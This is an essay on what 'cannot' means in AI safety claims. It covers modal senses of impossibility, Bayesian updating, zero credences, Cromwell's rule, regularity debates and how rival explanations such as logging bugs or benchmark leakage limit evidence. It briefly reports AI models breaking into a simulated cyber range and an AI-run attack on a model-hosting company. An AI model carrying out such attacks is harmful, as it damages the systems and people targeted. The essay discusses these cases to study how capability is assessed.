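# Claims of impossibility in AI safety arguments

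## What it means to call an outcome impossible

In arguments about AI safety, a claim of impossibility is a statement that an AI system cannot do something or that some failure cannot happen. A typical example is "This model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack." Developers make such claims about a new model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) when they decide whether to release it. Sceptics make them about what machines will never manage, and both camps in the dispute over AI catastrophe make them about the future. Often the evidence shows only that the outcome is unlikely or that nobody has seen it yet. The difference matters when new evidence appears, because a strong enough warning sign can change the mind of someone who thinks an attack very unlikely but should have no effect on someone who has sincerely put the chance at zero.

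One difficulty in interpreting the sentence about the novice is determining whose ability it describes. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* distinguishes a model's ability to do something from a user's ability to do it with the model. Inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using a model that is itself unable to create it. The sentence about the novice concerns the user's ability, so testing the model alone does not settle whether the sentence is true.

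The larger difficulty is that the meaning of "cannot" depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with ten examples, each of which has a true reading. Nothing can travel faster than light because a law of nature excludes it, you cannot leave the palace because the doors are locked, and Fred cannot be the killer because the evidence clears him. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argued that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. An ape cannot speak Finnish, given its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could, given his own larynx and nervous system, but he could not if the relevant facts also included his never having had lessons.

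Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that Lewis's account fails if "compatible" means logically compatible, which is how he reads Lewis. Speaking Finnish without ever having learnt it involves no contradiction. The objection seems right. The natural repair is to hold fixed some laws and regularities as well as the particular facts, such as the regularity that people do not speak languages they have never encountered. It is still useful to ask what someone who says "cannot" is holding fixed. For claims about AI, there are five common answers.

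### Five meanings of "cannot"

An outcome is *logically impossible* when it is inconsistent with the laws of logic, which is the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, a model that refuses every request about breaking into computers cannot answer such a request. This is true without any testing, but it is almost no use to a security team, because they can't learn from logic alone whether the model they bought refuses every such request. Mathematical impossibility results can be more informative. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. An AI system is a program, so it can't do this either. The theorem does not rule out a system that answers correctly for nearly all the programs anyone cares about.

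*Physically impossible* outcomes involve no contradiction, but the laws of nature exclude them. However capable it is, an AI agent in London cannot send a command to a server in New York and receive the reply within ten milliseconds, because light needs about 37 milliseconds for the round trip. Another of the encyclopedia's examples, that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, is true only because nobody has built a plane that fast. Confusing this kind of technological limit with a physical one matters to claims about AI. Philosophers also disagree about whether the laws of nature could have been different, but that dispute doesn't affect claims about AI, because nobody can build a computer in a world with other laws.

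Most claims about a named model concern what is *impossible for this system as built*. The speaker holds fixed the system's design, training and connections. A chatbot that only returns text, with no software linking it to a network, cannot itself open a connection to a bank's server. Adding a tool that runs code on a connected machine makes that statement false, although the model itself is unchanged. The claim therefore depends on what counts as part of "this system", which Harding and Sharadin regard as largely a matter of convention. They identify a language model with the core function that turns a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) into scores for the next token. They treat the prompt, the method of picking a token from the scores, the content filters and the outside tools as background conditions. On that convention, a company that says "the model cannot" because a filter blocks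 the answer is describing the effect of the filter, which is not part of the model.

Whether a model "cannot" do something also depends on its training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model acquires only through further training. "Cannot" is true of the model before further training if the skill is absent, but false if the skill is latent, however badly the model does when simply asked.

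A later version of a model may do what the current one can't. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results on the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated network for test attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not break the range in any attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in every completed run, without human help and by routes the designers had not planted. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public products would do with safeguards on.

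An outcome may also be *impossible in practice*, meaning that the system can't produce it within given resources and time but could with more of either. Suppose an AI agent tries to open an encrypted file by guessing a 128-bit key, at a trillion guesses a second. Trying every key would take about 10^19 years. Logic and physics still allow the first guess to be right, and the calculation covers only this method. A flaw in the cipher might cut the work to an afternoon. An imaginary model that Harding and Sharadin call UNIFORM is a purer case. It ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary, so it has some chance of producing any given text, including a working attack program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token program is about one in 10^470. Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM.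 They are surely right, even though no law and nothing in how UNIFORM works rules out the attack program. For the novice, the relevant resources include a laptop, a few weeks and a subscription to the model, and a claim that something "cannot" be done is hard to check unless it states such resources.

In its weakest use, "that cannot happen" means only that nothing we know suggests it. This is easy to confuse with a stronger claim, such as a detective's "Fred cannot be the killer", which rests on evidence that excludes Fred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a proposition epistemically necessary for a person when that person's evidence, together with ideal reasoning, is enough to exclude its negation. The detective's claim meets that standard, but someone who knows of nothing to suggest an attack may have no evidence either way. Both kinds of claim depend on who is speaking. In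 *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) looks back at a real AI-run attack on a company that hosts AI models and finds that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) had already given reason to expect that leading models were capable of it. An onlooker who had read neither could truthfully have said that nothing they knew suggested it.

Like "impossible", "possible" can describe either the state of the evidence or what could really happen. Before anyone had done the chemistry, it was possible, for all anyone knew, that gold had atomic number 78. But the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that gold could never have had that atomic number, because having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold. Someone who calls an AI disaster possible only because nobody has ruled it out is describing the evidence, and has not yet shown that the disaster could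 really happen.

### Unlikely, and unseen

A very unlikely outcome can happen, and probably will if enough people try often enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of solving them under a limit on computation. It uses the term "statistical impossibility" when that chance is below a vanishingly small bound. The model solves a task reliably when the chance is above a separate, higher threshold, and it solves tasks between the two on some runs but not others. The "impossibility" label is reasonable for a bound that shrinks towards zero, but misleading for a probability that is merely small. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a working attack on each attempt, a user who tries once will almost certainly fail. But 10,000 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 50,000 give more than 99 percent.

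Reliability is a poor standard for some dangers. Harding and Sharadin generally require a model to succeed reliably before they say it has an ability, but they allow an exception for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, where people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation. A claim that a model cannot do something may therefore be true if it means the model cannot do it reliably, but false if it means the model cannot do it at all, which is the sense a security team needs.

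"We have not seen it" is weaker still, because it only reports the past. Lewis's example is Tim, a time traveller who goes back to 1920 and tries to shoot his grandfather the next year. Tim has a fine rifle, long practice and an easy shot, but he fails for some commonplace reason, perhaps a noise or a loss of nerve. Lewis argues that this does not prove Tim unable, because people often fail at things they are able to do. The same is true of models. A model that succeeds at a task once in 50 tries on average will fail ten times in a row about 82 percent of the time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a single failed test item may be due to ambiguous wording, unstable model output or grading software that misreads the answer. Scores can also rise when testers change the prompt or the way they sample answers, even though the model is the same.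 Observing that GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy is therefore not enough to show that it cannot. That claim also needs evidence about how many attempts the testers made and how hard they worked to bring out the skill.

People can also get from "won't" to "can't" by counting the future among the facts held fixed, a shortcut that Lewis attributes to fatalists. On that assumption, whatever will not happen cannot happen. A developer takes this shortcut if they are sure that no customer will misuse a model and conclude that no customer can.

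### Credence and Bayes' rule

How confident a person is that something is impossible is separate from the kind of impossibility they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the word *credence* for a person's degree of belief in a claim, which can be written as a probability between 0 and 1. A tester might have a credence of 0.9 that a model, as built, cannot find a certain kind of software flaw, and so a credence of 0.1 that it can. The word "cannot" is part of the claim, and the 0.9 is the tester's confidence in it. Reporting the claim without the 0.9 presents a fairly confident opinion as a certainty.

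A *prior* is the credence a person has before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the credence afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and revising credences in this way goes by the name of *conditioning*. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 0.2 makes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

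The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive test result, it is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

Suppose the prior probability that a model has the skill of finding a certain kind of flaw is 0.2. Models with the skill pass a test for it 90 percent of the time, and models without it pass 15 percent of the time, perhaps because the answers were in their training data. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, so the odds that it has the skill rise from 1:4 to 6:4, and the posterior probability is 0.6. Equivalently, of 100 such models, 20 have the skill and 18 of those pass, while 12 of the other 80 also pass, so 18 of the 30 that pass have the skill.

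If the model had failed, it would have been one of 70 failures, 2 of them by models with the skill, so the posterior would have been about 0.03. That is much lower than 0.2, but it doesn't amount to "cannot". No single result of this test can bring the credence to zero, since models with the skill sometimes fail. But a credence that starts at zero stays there, because multiplying zero by six still gives zero. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths.

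### Who acts on the word

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it before a major decision such as a release, an independent reviewer checks it, and a company board or a regulator then decides whether to go ahead. Those readers act on the word "cannot" because, if a model lacks the capability to cause the harm, they need not ask whether its filters hold or whether its users are honest. This is called an inability argument. In the example the paper sketches, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million. The supporting argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, so a reader has to work out which sense of "not capable"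 could support so small a probability.

Some people claim that AI cannot become dangerous and others that nobody can make it safe, and both claims can be read in all the ways described above. "AI cannot become dangerous" may rest on a limit of present systems that the next system may not share, or on the speaker having seen no sign of danger. "Nobody can make AI safe" may refer to a theorem, or to the failure of the methods tried so far. Buhl and colleagues are more careful on this point than many who argue about it. They write that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and they call for research into new safety techniques, which suggests that they do not think the problem is impossible to solve.

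## Why a probability of zero cannot be revised

Suppose that someone reviewing a model before release gives a credence of exactly zero to a hypothesis H, that the model can break into a company's server. The definition of conditional probability then settles what any test result E can do to that credence. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give the standard version, which applies only when E has a probability above zero:

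P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If H has a probability of zero, so does "H and E", because it cannot be more probable than H alone. The probability of H given E is that zero divided by the probability of E, so it is also zero. This holds for any result, or series of results, that the reviewer thought had some chance of happening. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that a credence of one is just as fixed, because it amounts to a credence of zero in the opposite claim.

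If each pass on a test has a likelihood ratio of 6, three independent passes multiply the odds by 216 and raise a colleague's probability from 1 percent to about 69 percent. The reviewer's probability started at zero and would stay there after any number of passes.

Giving a hypothesis zero probability also distorts the reviewer's other opinions, because the credence that the evidence would have sent to that hypothesis goes to a rival explanation instead, however strained. Say the reviewer gives zero to H, the hypothesis that the model has the skill, 99.9 percent to "the model lacks the skill and the test log is sound", and 0.1 percent to "the model lacks the skill and someone faked a break-in". The log then shows a break-in. A sound log could not show one if the model lacks the skill, so conditioning makes the reviewer certain that someone faked it. If the reviewer had first moved one percentage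 point from the sound-log hypothesis to H, and a skilled model was sure to break in, the same log would have raised H to about 91 percent.

The calculation fails if the reviewer has also assigned zero probability to fakery and every other rival explanation. The probability of E is the sum of P(E and H) and P(E and not-H). The first term is zero because P(H) is zero, and the second is zero because, with every rival ruled out, E could only have come about through H. So P(E) = 0, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the reviewer had left some probability for fakery, Bayes' rule would have kept H at zero, but here the reviewer has to use something other than Bayes' rule to decide what to believe next.

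Evidence is often doubtful, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose a blurred screen recording raises the reviewer's credence in E, that the model opened the server's files, to 0.7 and no further. Jeffrey's rule averages the two conditional probabilities:

new P(H) = 0.7 × P(H given E) + 0.3 × P(H given not-E)

Jeffrey's rule sets a claim's new probability to a weighted average of its prior probabilities conditional on E and on not-E. If the claim started at probability zero, and E and not-E both had positive probability, then both conditional probabilities are zero, and so is their weighted average. If E had probability zero, the rule requires a conditional probability that doesn't exist. Easwaran (2014) therefore remarks, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, that switching to Jeffrey's rule makes no relevant difference to this problem.

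Jeffrey's rule helps with a related problem. Ordinary conditioning gives whatever a person learns a credence of 1, and so gives its negation a credence of 0. A tester who conditions on "this log is genuine" can therefore never learn by later conditioning that the log was forged. Jeffrey's rule lets the tester keep some doubt about the log and act on it later.

### Cromwell's rule

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, derived the result for a quantity with a finite number of possible values. He noted that nothing in the usual Bayesian theory forbids a probability of zero, but thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence". He therefore proposed an extra requirement that no possible value have probability zero. He suggested calling it Cromwell's rule, because Oliver Cromwell had urged the Church of Scotland in a 1650 letter to "think it possible you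 may be mistaken". In a later passage, quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley tells readers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He says one in a million is enough, but that with a probability of zero, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change their minds.

A model of the data can also assign zero probability to a hypothesis without anyone explicitly calling it impossible. Lindley gives the example of a scientist who treats a long sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, this scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. These probabilities are consistent, but they give no weight to the possibility that the coin is biased. A second scientist allows for every possible bias and so learns from the 100 zeros. But if the digits strictly alternate,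 this scientist also ends up with a probability near one half for the next digit, because the model assigns zero probability to each digit depending on the one before. A third scientist allows for that dependence but fails on the repeating pattern 011.

Lindley says people can work with a simple model, without tracking every conceivable hypothesis, while reserving a small probability that the model is false. He shows that if this probability is *e*, treating the model as certainly true changes any other probability by less than 2*e*. A security team that is 99.9 percent sure a model lacks some skill can therefore plan an ordinary week as if it were sure, and its forecasts will be off by less than 0.2 percentage points. The approximation stops being safe when surprising data arrive, because they may have raised *e* a great deal, and the team can only calculate the increase if it has kept the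 original 0.1 percent.

Lindley exempts logical facts from the rule, such as the millionth digit of π, which he says a long and accurate calculation can establish. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) goes further. Yudkowsky converts probabilities into the logarithm of the odds, measured in decibels, so that pieces of evidence can be added together. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 starts at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20, which brings the claim to −20, a probability of about 0.01. On this scale the step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 is 10 decibels, while the step from 0.502 to 0.503 is about 0.02. Zero and one lie at minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move a claim to either. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that they are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer.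 His proposal covers logical facts too, so even "53 is prime" would have a probability below 1.

Rejecting 1 as a probability is difficult because the rest of probability theory uses it. If rain has probability 0.3 and no rain 0.7, the addition rule gives "rain or no rain" a probability of 1. Anyone who denies this has to give up the addition rule or refuse to assign that sentence a probability. Yudkowsky admits that some theorems would need new proofs. He considers a special symbol for "all possibilities I haven't considered", which would let the total come to certainty, but he would rather do without it. The decibel scale shows that a series of observations cannot make a doubtful claim certain, but not that a proof cannot.

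The proposal is still partly right. Lindley's exemption is for *accurate* calculations, and whether someone has calculated accurately is an empirical question, to which Cromwell's rule does apply. One can give a theorem a probability of 1 and still doubt that a written argument proves it. Doubting the written argument seems better than doubting arithmetic, and it leaves the addition rule intact.

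### Possible outcomes with probability zero

Some philosophers go further than Lindley and hold that rationality requires giving every possible outcome a probability above zero. This requirement is called *regularity*, and the finite cases Lindley had in mind are the easy ones for it. Tang shows in *Regularity Reformulated* that its defenders mean different things by "possible". Abner Shimony meant logically possible, David Lewis seems to have meant true in some way the world could have been, and Robert Stalnaker meant compatible with what the person knows.

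The choice of reading matters for anyone who wants to use regularity against a confident sceptic. On the logical reading, it would be irrational for people to be certain that they exist, because there is no contradiction in their never having been born. Tang has the opposite worry about a reading based on knowledge or belief, that it is far too lenient. Someone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could give that claim a credence of 1 without breaking the rule. Similarly, a reviewer who is sincerely convinced that a model can't break into the server could give a break-in a credence of zero and still satisfy regularity.

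Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended regularity largely because of how a zero probability affects learning. Someone who gives a claim probability zero and learns only by conditioning will never believe it, whatever the evidence, and Lewis thought no reasonable person would learn that way. He also wanted to be able to condition on any evidence E that could turn out true, which the standard formula doesn't allow when P(E) = 0.

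Shimony argued that a person with zero credence in H should think it fair to sell, for nothing, a bet that pays the buyer £1 if H is true. The seller cannot gain from this and might lose. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) extends the argument to any set of credences that cannot form part of a regular probability function. For any such set, someone can construct a series of bets with a possibility of loss and none of gain. Easwaran replies that a bet needn't be fair just because its price equals its expected value. Even when accepting and declining both have an expected value of zero, a sensible person can decline because they could lose but not gain by accepting.

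The best-known case against regularity involves a dart with an infinitely fine point that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. A vertical line divides the board exactly in half. The dart has a probability of one tenth of landing in a strip around the line that is one tenth as wide as the board, and one thousandth for a strip one thousandth as wide. The line lies inside every such strip, so the probability of hitting it must be below 1/n for every whole number n, and the only ordinary real number a probability that small can equal is zero. Yet the dart could hit the line, and if it doesn't, it will hit some other vertical line that also had a probability of zero.

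Skyrms and Lewis answered that the probability could be *infinitesimal*, greater than zero but smaller than every 1/n. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson had constructed a consistent number system, the hyperreals, that contains such numbers. Timothy Williamson then gave an example meant to show that regularity fails even with infinitesimals. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads, and *y* the probability that every toss after the first does. Since the first toss is independent of the rest, *x* = *y*/2. But the tosses from the second onwards are the same kind of process as the whole series, starting a second later, so Williamson argues that *x* = *y*. Together the equations give *x* = *x*/2, whose only solution is zero, even in the hyperreals.

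Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, rejects the equation *x* = *y*, where *x* is the probability that every toss lands heads and *y* is the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. Only one sequence satisfies the first condition, but two satisfy the second, because the first toss can land either way. Howson notes that mathematicians had already found consistent assignments that give every sequence the same infinitesimal probability, with *y* equal to 2*x*. This shows that Williamson's argument does not derive a contradiction from infinitesimal probabilities. However, it also means that the probability of an endless run of heads depends, by an infinitesimal amount, on which toss one starts counting from, which conflicts with Williamson's intuition that the starting point should not matter.

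Alan Hájek objects that infinitesimal credences are ineffable, since nobody can say which of the infinitely many infinitesimals is theirs. Easwaran develops this into an argument about what a person's credences could consist in. He argues that credences depend on physical facts, which real numbers describe. But no function from real numbers to infinitesimals can be proved to exist without the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory which asserts that certain sets exist without showing how to construct them. He thinks it implausible that anything in a human brain has such complexity. Howson answers that Kanovei and Shelah explicitly defined a particular hyperreal system in 2004, so the choice of system need not be arbitrary. Easwaran, who knew of their result, replies that it too relies on the axiom of choice. Infinitesimals also can't preserve regularity in every case, since Alexander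 Pruss proves in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* that if there are enough possibilities, no regular assignment exists, even with hyperreal values.

Another of Easwaran's points is more damaging where learning is concerned. If H has an infinitesimal prior and E an ordinary positive one, then the posterior, P(H and E) / P(E), is also infinitesimal. Ordinary evidence can therefore never raise the credence in H to even one in a trillion, so infinitesimals don't remove the stubbornness that defenders of regularity wanted to avoid.

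It therefore seems best to accept that an outcome can have probability zero and still be possible. Easwaran suggests distinguishing possible from impossible outcomes with a separate list of the possibilities that a person takes seriously. That list would include the dart hitting the line, which has probability zero, but not a round square. How to rank possible outcomes with probability zero is unsettled. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to Easwaran's ranking and to similar ones by Hájek and Bruno de Finetti. Mancosu and Massas report that new theories of infinitesimal probability have revived the whole debate.

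Little of this affects a question such as "Will a model do X by 2030?" Zeros are unavoidable in the dart example because uncountably many lines have to share a total probability of 1. The question about the model has only two answers, and even a forecaster who wants to predict the month has only a few dozen to consider. The forecaster can give every one of them a positive probability, so any zero is the forecaster's choice rather than a mathematical requirement.

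The way a person sets up a yes-or-no question can still give one of the answers a probability of zero. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's rate of dangerous failure is exactly zero, and starts by spreading credence evenly over all rates between 0 and 1. Every exact rate, including zero, then has probability zero. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester should expect a failure on the next run with a probability of about 0.1 percent. But the credence that the model *never* fails is still zero, and a million more clean runs won't change that. A tester who wants evidence to be able to support the claim that failure is impossible has to give that claim some probability at the start.

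### People who say "impossible" and change their minds

The derivation applies only to someone who has a credence of exactly zero and revises it only by conditioning. It therefore doesn't conflict with the fact that people call things impossible, see them happen and change their minds. Those people don't meet at least one of the two conditions. Usually their credence was never exactly zero, and by "impossible" they meant something like "not worth discussing".

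Lindley explains probability by comparing a bet on an event with a bet on drawing a white ball from an urn. The same comparison can test whether a sceptic's credence in H is really zero. The sceptic chooses between a prize if H turns out to be true and the same prize for drawing the single white ball from an urn of a million. Someone with a credence of zero will choose the urn however many balls it holds. A sceptic who switches to H as balls are added has a positive credence, and the number of balls at the switch gives a rough idea of its size. Because the prize is the same in both cases, a dislike of large losses can't explain the choice. I suspect few people would keep choosing the urn forever, and readers can test this on a claim of their own.

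It would be unfair to call someone closed-minded just for writing "cannot" in a report. But whatever the writer meant, a reader who takes the word literally may assign the event a probability of zero in their own calculations, and no later evidence could then revise it.

### Changing a zero by other means

A person who really is at zero can still get away from it, but not with the standard version of Bayes' rule. One way is to change what conditional probability means. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each treated it as basic, instead of defining it by a division. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, set out Rényi's version for a finite number of possibilities. For every event G that a person might learn, there is a separate set of probabilities p_G, which must satisfy two conditions. Having learned G, the person is certain of G. And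 whenever E is part of F, and F is part of G,

p_G(E) = p_G(F) × p_F(E)

Let F be "the model breaks into a sealed test server" and E be "it does so by its own skill", and suppose the reviewer gives both a probability of zero. The equation becomes 0 = 0 × p_F(E), which any value of p_F(E) satisfies. The reviewer can therefore decide in advance that if the model ever does break in, the credence that it used its own skill will be 0.8. This is like keeping a stack of back-up opinions. If something happens that the top opinion gave no chance, the reviewer discards that opinion and uses the highest one in the stack that allowed for what happened.

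This approach requires the person to already have an opinion about what to believe after each event to which they give probability zero, and its rules hardly restrict that opinion. In an example from Yang and Brandenburger, there are four possibilities, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and Alice and Bob both start out certain of *d*. When Alice learns that the truth is *b* or *c*, she becomes certain of *b*. When Bob learns that it is *a*, *b* or *c*, he becomes certain of *c*. Their shared starting probabilities did not determine what either of them should believe after *d* was ruled out. The approach also helps only when something with probability zero happens. As Easwaran notes, evidence that the reviewer thought merely unlikely still leaves the probability at zero, so a long run of impressive test results would not raise it if the reviewer had given that run any probability above zero.

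The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different solution, letting people withdraw a full belief. On his view, a person's full beliefs determine what they regard as seriously possible, and everything else has probability zero. Suppose the reviewer is certain about the server because they fully believe that the model has no network connection. The network log then shows traffic coming from the model. The reviewer can't consistently accept the log and keep the belief, and may give up the belief. The break-in becomes a serious possibility again, with a positive probability that ordinary conditioning can then revise. Levi also allowed people to withdraw a belief without such a contradiction, to give an attractive rival theory a fair hearing.

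This is probably closest to what sensible people do when evidence contradicts something they were certain of. But the evidence doesn't determine which belief to give up, since the reviewer could have doubted the log instead. Levi's advice was to give up whichever belief would sacrifice the least information of value, which takes judgement. The new probability of a break-in can't be calculated from the old one, which was zero, so it has to come from a view the reviewer already held about what would be probable if they were certain of less. People who fully believe a claim see no chance that they are wrong, so it can be hard for them to see why a rival claim deserves consideration. Easwaran also thinks that giving up a certainty probably requires something other than conditioning, and points to formal theories of belief revision that deal with it.

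People often rule out a hypothesis without meaning to, because they never thought of it. Lindley imagines a scientist who believes a sequence of ones and zeros is random and then notices a 1 in every prime-numbered place and a 0 in every composite one. He says there is no reasonable alternative to randomness, so the scientist can only conclude that something unusual has happened. But many readers will immediately suspect that somebody wrote out the sequence from a table of primes. If the scientist's list of hypotheses left that out and the probabilities on the list added up to 1, the omission had the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

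The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory, called reverse Bayesianism, of how probabilities should change when someone adds a hypothesis to their list. The probabilities of the old hypotheses shrink in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Say a tester is 60 percent sure that a model passed a test by skill and 40 percent sure that it had seen the answers in training. A colleague then points out that the model could have read the answers off the grading server during the test. If the tester gives this new explanation 30 percent, the other two fall to 42 and 28 percent, still in the ratio of three to two.

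The theory doesn't determine the 30 percent figure, and it isn't obvious that the old ratio should stay the same. A tester who realises that the answers were on an open server may well decide that they were also more likely to have been in the training data. Reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of" would at least prevent the list from adding up to 1 too soon. But to update that reserve by Bayes' rule, the tester would need to know how probable the test result is under an explanation nobody has yet described, and it's hard to see how anyone could work that out.

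## How much evidence overturns a very small probability

Evidence can raise a very small probability, though not a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule gives the amount needed. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a certain model can break into the company's server at one in a million. The odds are then 1 to 999,999, so the reviewer needs a combined likelihood ratio of about a million to reach even odds. One observation is enough if it is a million times more probable if the model can break in than if it can't. Six independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 10 each are also enough. If the evidence is a series of independent test passes with a ratio of only 6 each, the reviewer needs eight.

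Most of the change in percentage points comes from the later observations. Four observations at 10 to 1 take the reviewer from 0.0001 percent to about 1 percent, and the reviewer would still say that the model almost certainly lacks the skill. Four more such observations take the reviewer from 1 percent to 99 percent. So a person who seems not to respond to evidence may be updating correctly from a low starting probability.

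This assumes that the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the skill, one result does not help us predict the next. Ten copies of one log count as one observation. Ten runs of one test on one server count for more than one, but less than ten independent observations, because whatever misled the tester on the first run may do so again.

### Reports that share a fault

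A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The first probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the second. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the logging software has a bug that records every attempt as a successful break-in. Then even if the model lacks the skill, the chance of seeing any number of successes in a row is at least 1 percent. The reports can multiply the odds by at most 100, however many come in, so the reviewer who began at one in a million can reach only about one in 10,000.

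The table below compares this case with one where the reports are independent. It assumes that a skilled model always produces a report of success and that, without the bug, each report on an unskilled model has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong.

| Reports of success | Likelihood ratio, no shared bug | Probability of skill | Likelihood ratio, 1% chance of shared bug | Probability of skill |
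|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 109,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 12 | 10^12 | 999,999 in a million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

After three reports, a fourth adds almost nothing. The reviewer would do better to look for the bug. If an audit of the software cut the chance of the bug from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the same six reports would raise the probability of skill to about 1 percent. A second logging system written by other people would also help, if it didn't share the bug.

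The same limit applies to evidence that a model *lacks* a skill. Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.2 that the model has the skill, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the test environment is broken in a way that would make any model fail. Repeated failures can then never lower the tester's probability below about one in 4,000, because a skilled model would also fail every time in a broken environment. Someone who wants to write "cannot" in a safety document may need a much smaller probability.

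### Rival explanations

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a real case in *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of his *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). In a series of telepathy experiments, a Mrs Stewart guessed cards with a one-in-five chance of being right by luck. She got 9,410 right out of 37,100, when luck would give about 7,420. If luck were the only alternative to telepathy, the likelihood ratio would be well over 10^100, enough to overturn any reasonable prior against telepathy.

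Jaynes insisted that he gave telepathy a probability above zero, but he was not persuaded because luck was not the only alternative. The experimenters might have made errors or selected their data, or somebody might have cheated. He considered each of these more plausible than telepathy from the start, and the scores ruled out none of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that telepathy has a prior of one in a million, error or deceit has a prior of one in 1,000, and luck has the rest. Suppose also that a score like Mrs Stewart's is equally probable under telepathy and under error or deceit. The score then eliminates luck but leaves the ratio of the other two at 1 to 1,000, so telepathy rises to about 0.1 percent and error or deceit to about 99.9 percent. Another 37,100 cards would not change these probabilities. Jaynes remarks that publishing sensational data of this kind "defeats its own purpose",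 because readers come to believe that there was deception. The logging bug in the table is a similar rival explanation, with a prior of 1 percent.

This reasoning doesn't let a sceptic dismiss every result as cheating, because evidence can count against cheating too. If the experimenters bring in an independent scorer and a sealed room, and the high scores continue, the probability of deceit has to fall, and a sceptic who reasons as Jaynes did will lower it. If the sceptic instead invents a new kind of deceit after every control, and gives it the old probability each time, the effect is the same as giving telepathy a starting probability of zero.

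When an AI model does well on a test, the explanation is often either that it has the skill or that the test questions leaked into its training data. Suppose a model gets 95 percent on a mathematics benchmark. Before seeing the score, a tester thought there was a 1 percent chance that the model had the mathematical skill, a 10 percent chance that it lacked the skill but had seen the questions, and an 89 percent chance of neither. The probability of such a high score is 0.9 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.001 under the third. Given the score, the probability of skill rises to about 9 percent and that of leakage to about 90 percent. The score is strong evidence against the third hypothesis, but the ratio of skill to leakage is still 1 to 10, and running the benchmark again won't change it.

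To separate the two hypotheses, the tester needs a result that is more probable under one than the other, such as a high score on new questions written after the training data was collected. Suppose a skilled model has an 80 percent chance of doing well on these, and a model that merely saw the old questions has a 2 percent chance. Doing well then has a likelihood ratio of 40, which raises the odds of skill from 1:10 to 4:1, or a probability of about 80 percent. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI forecasting by using only questions about future events whose answers nobody yet knew, so no answer could have been in the training data.

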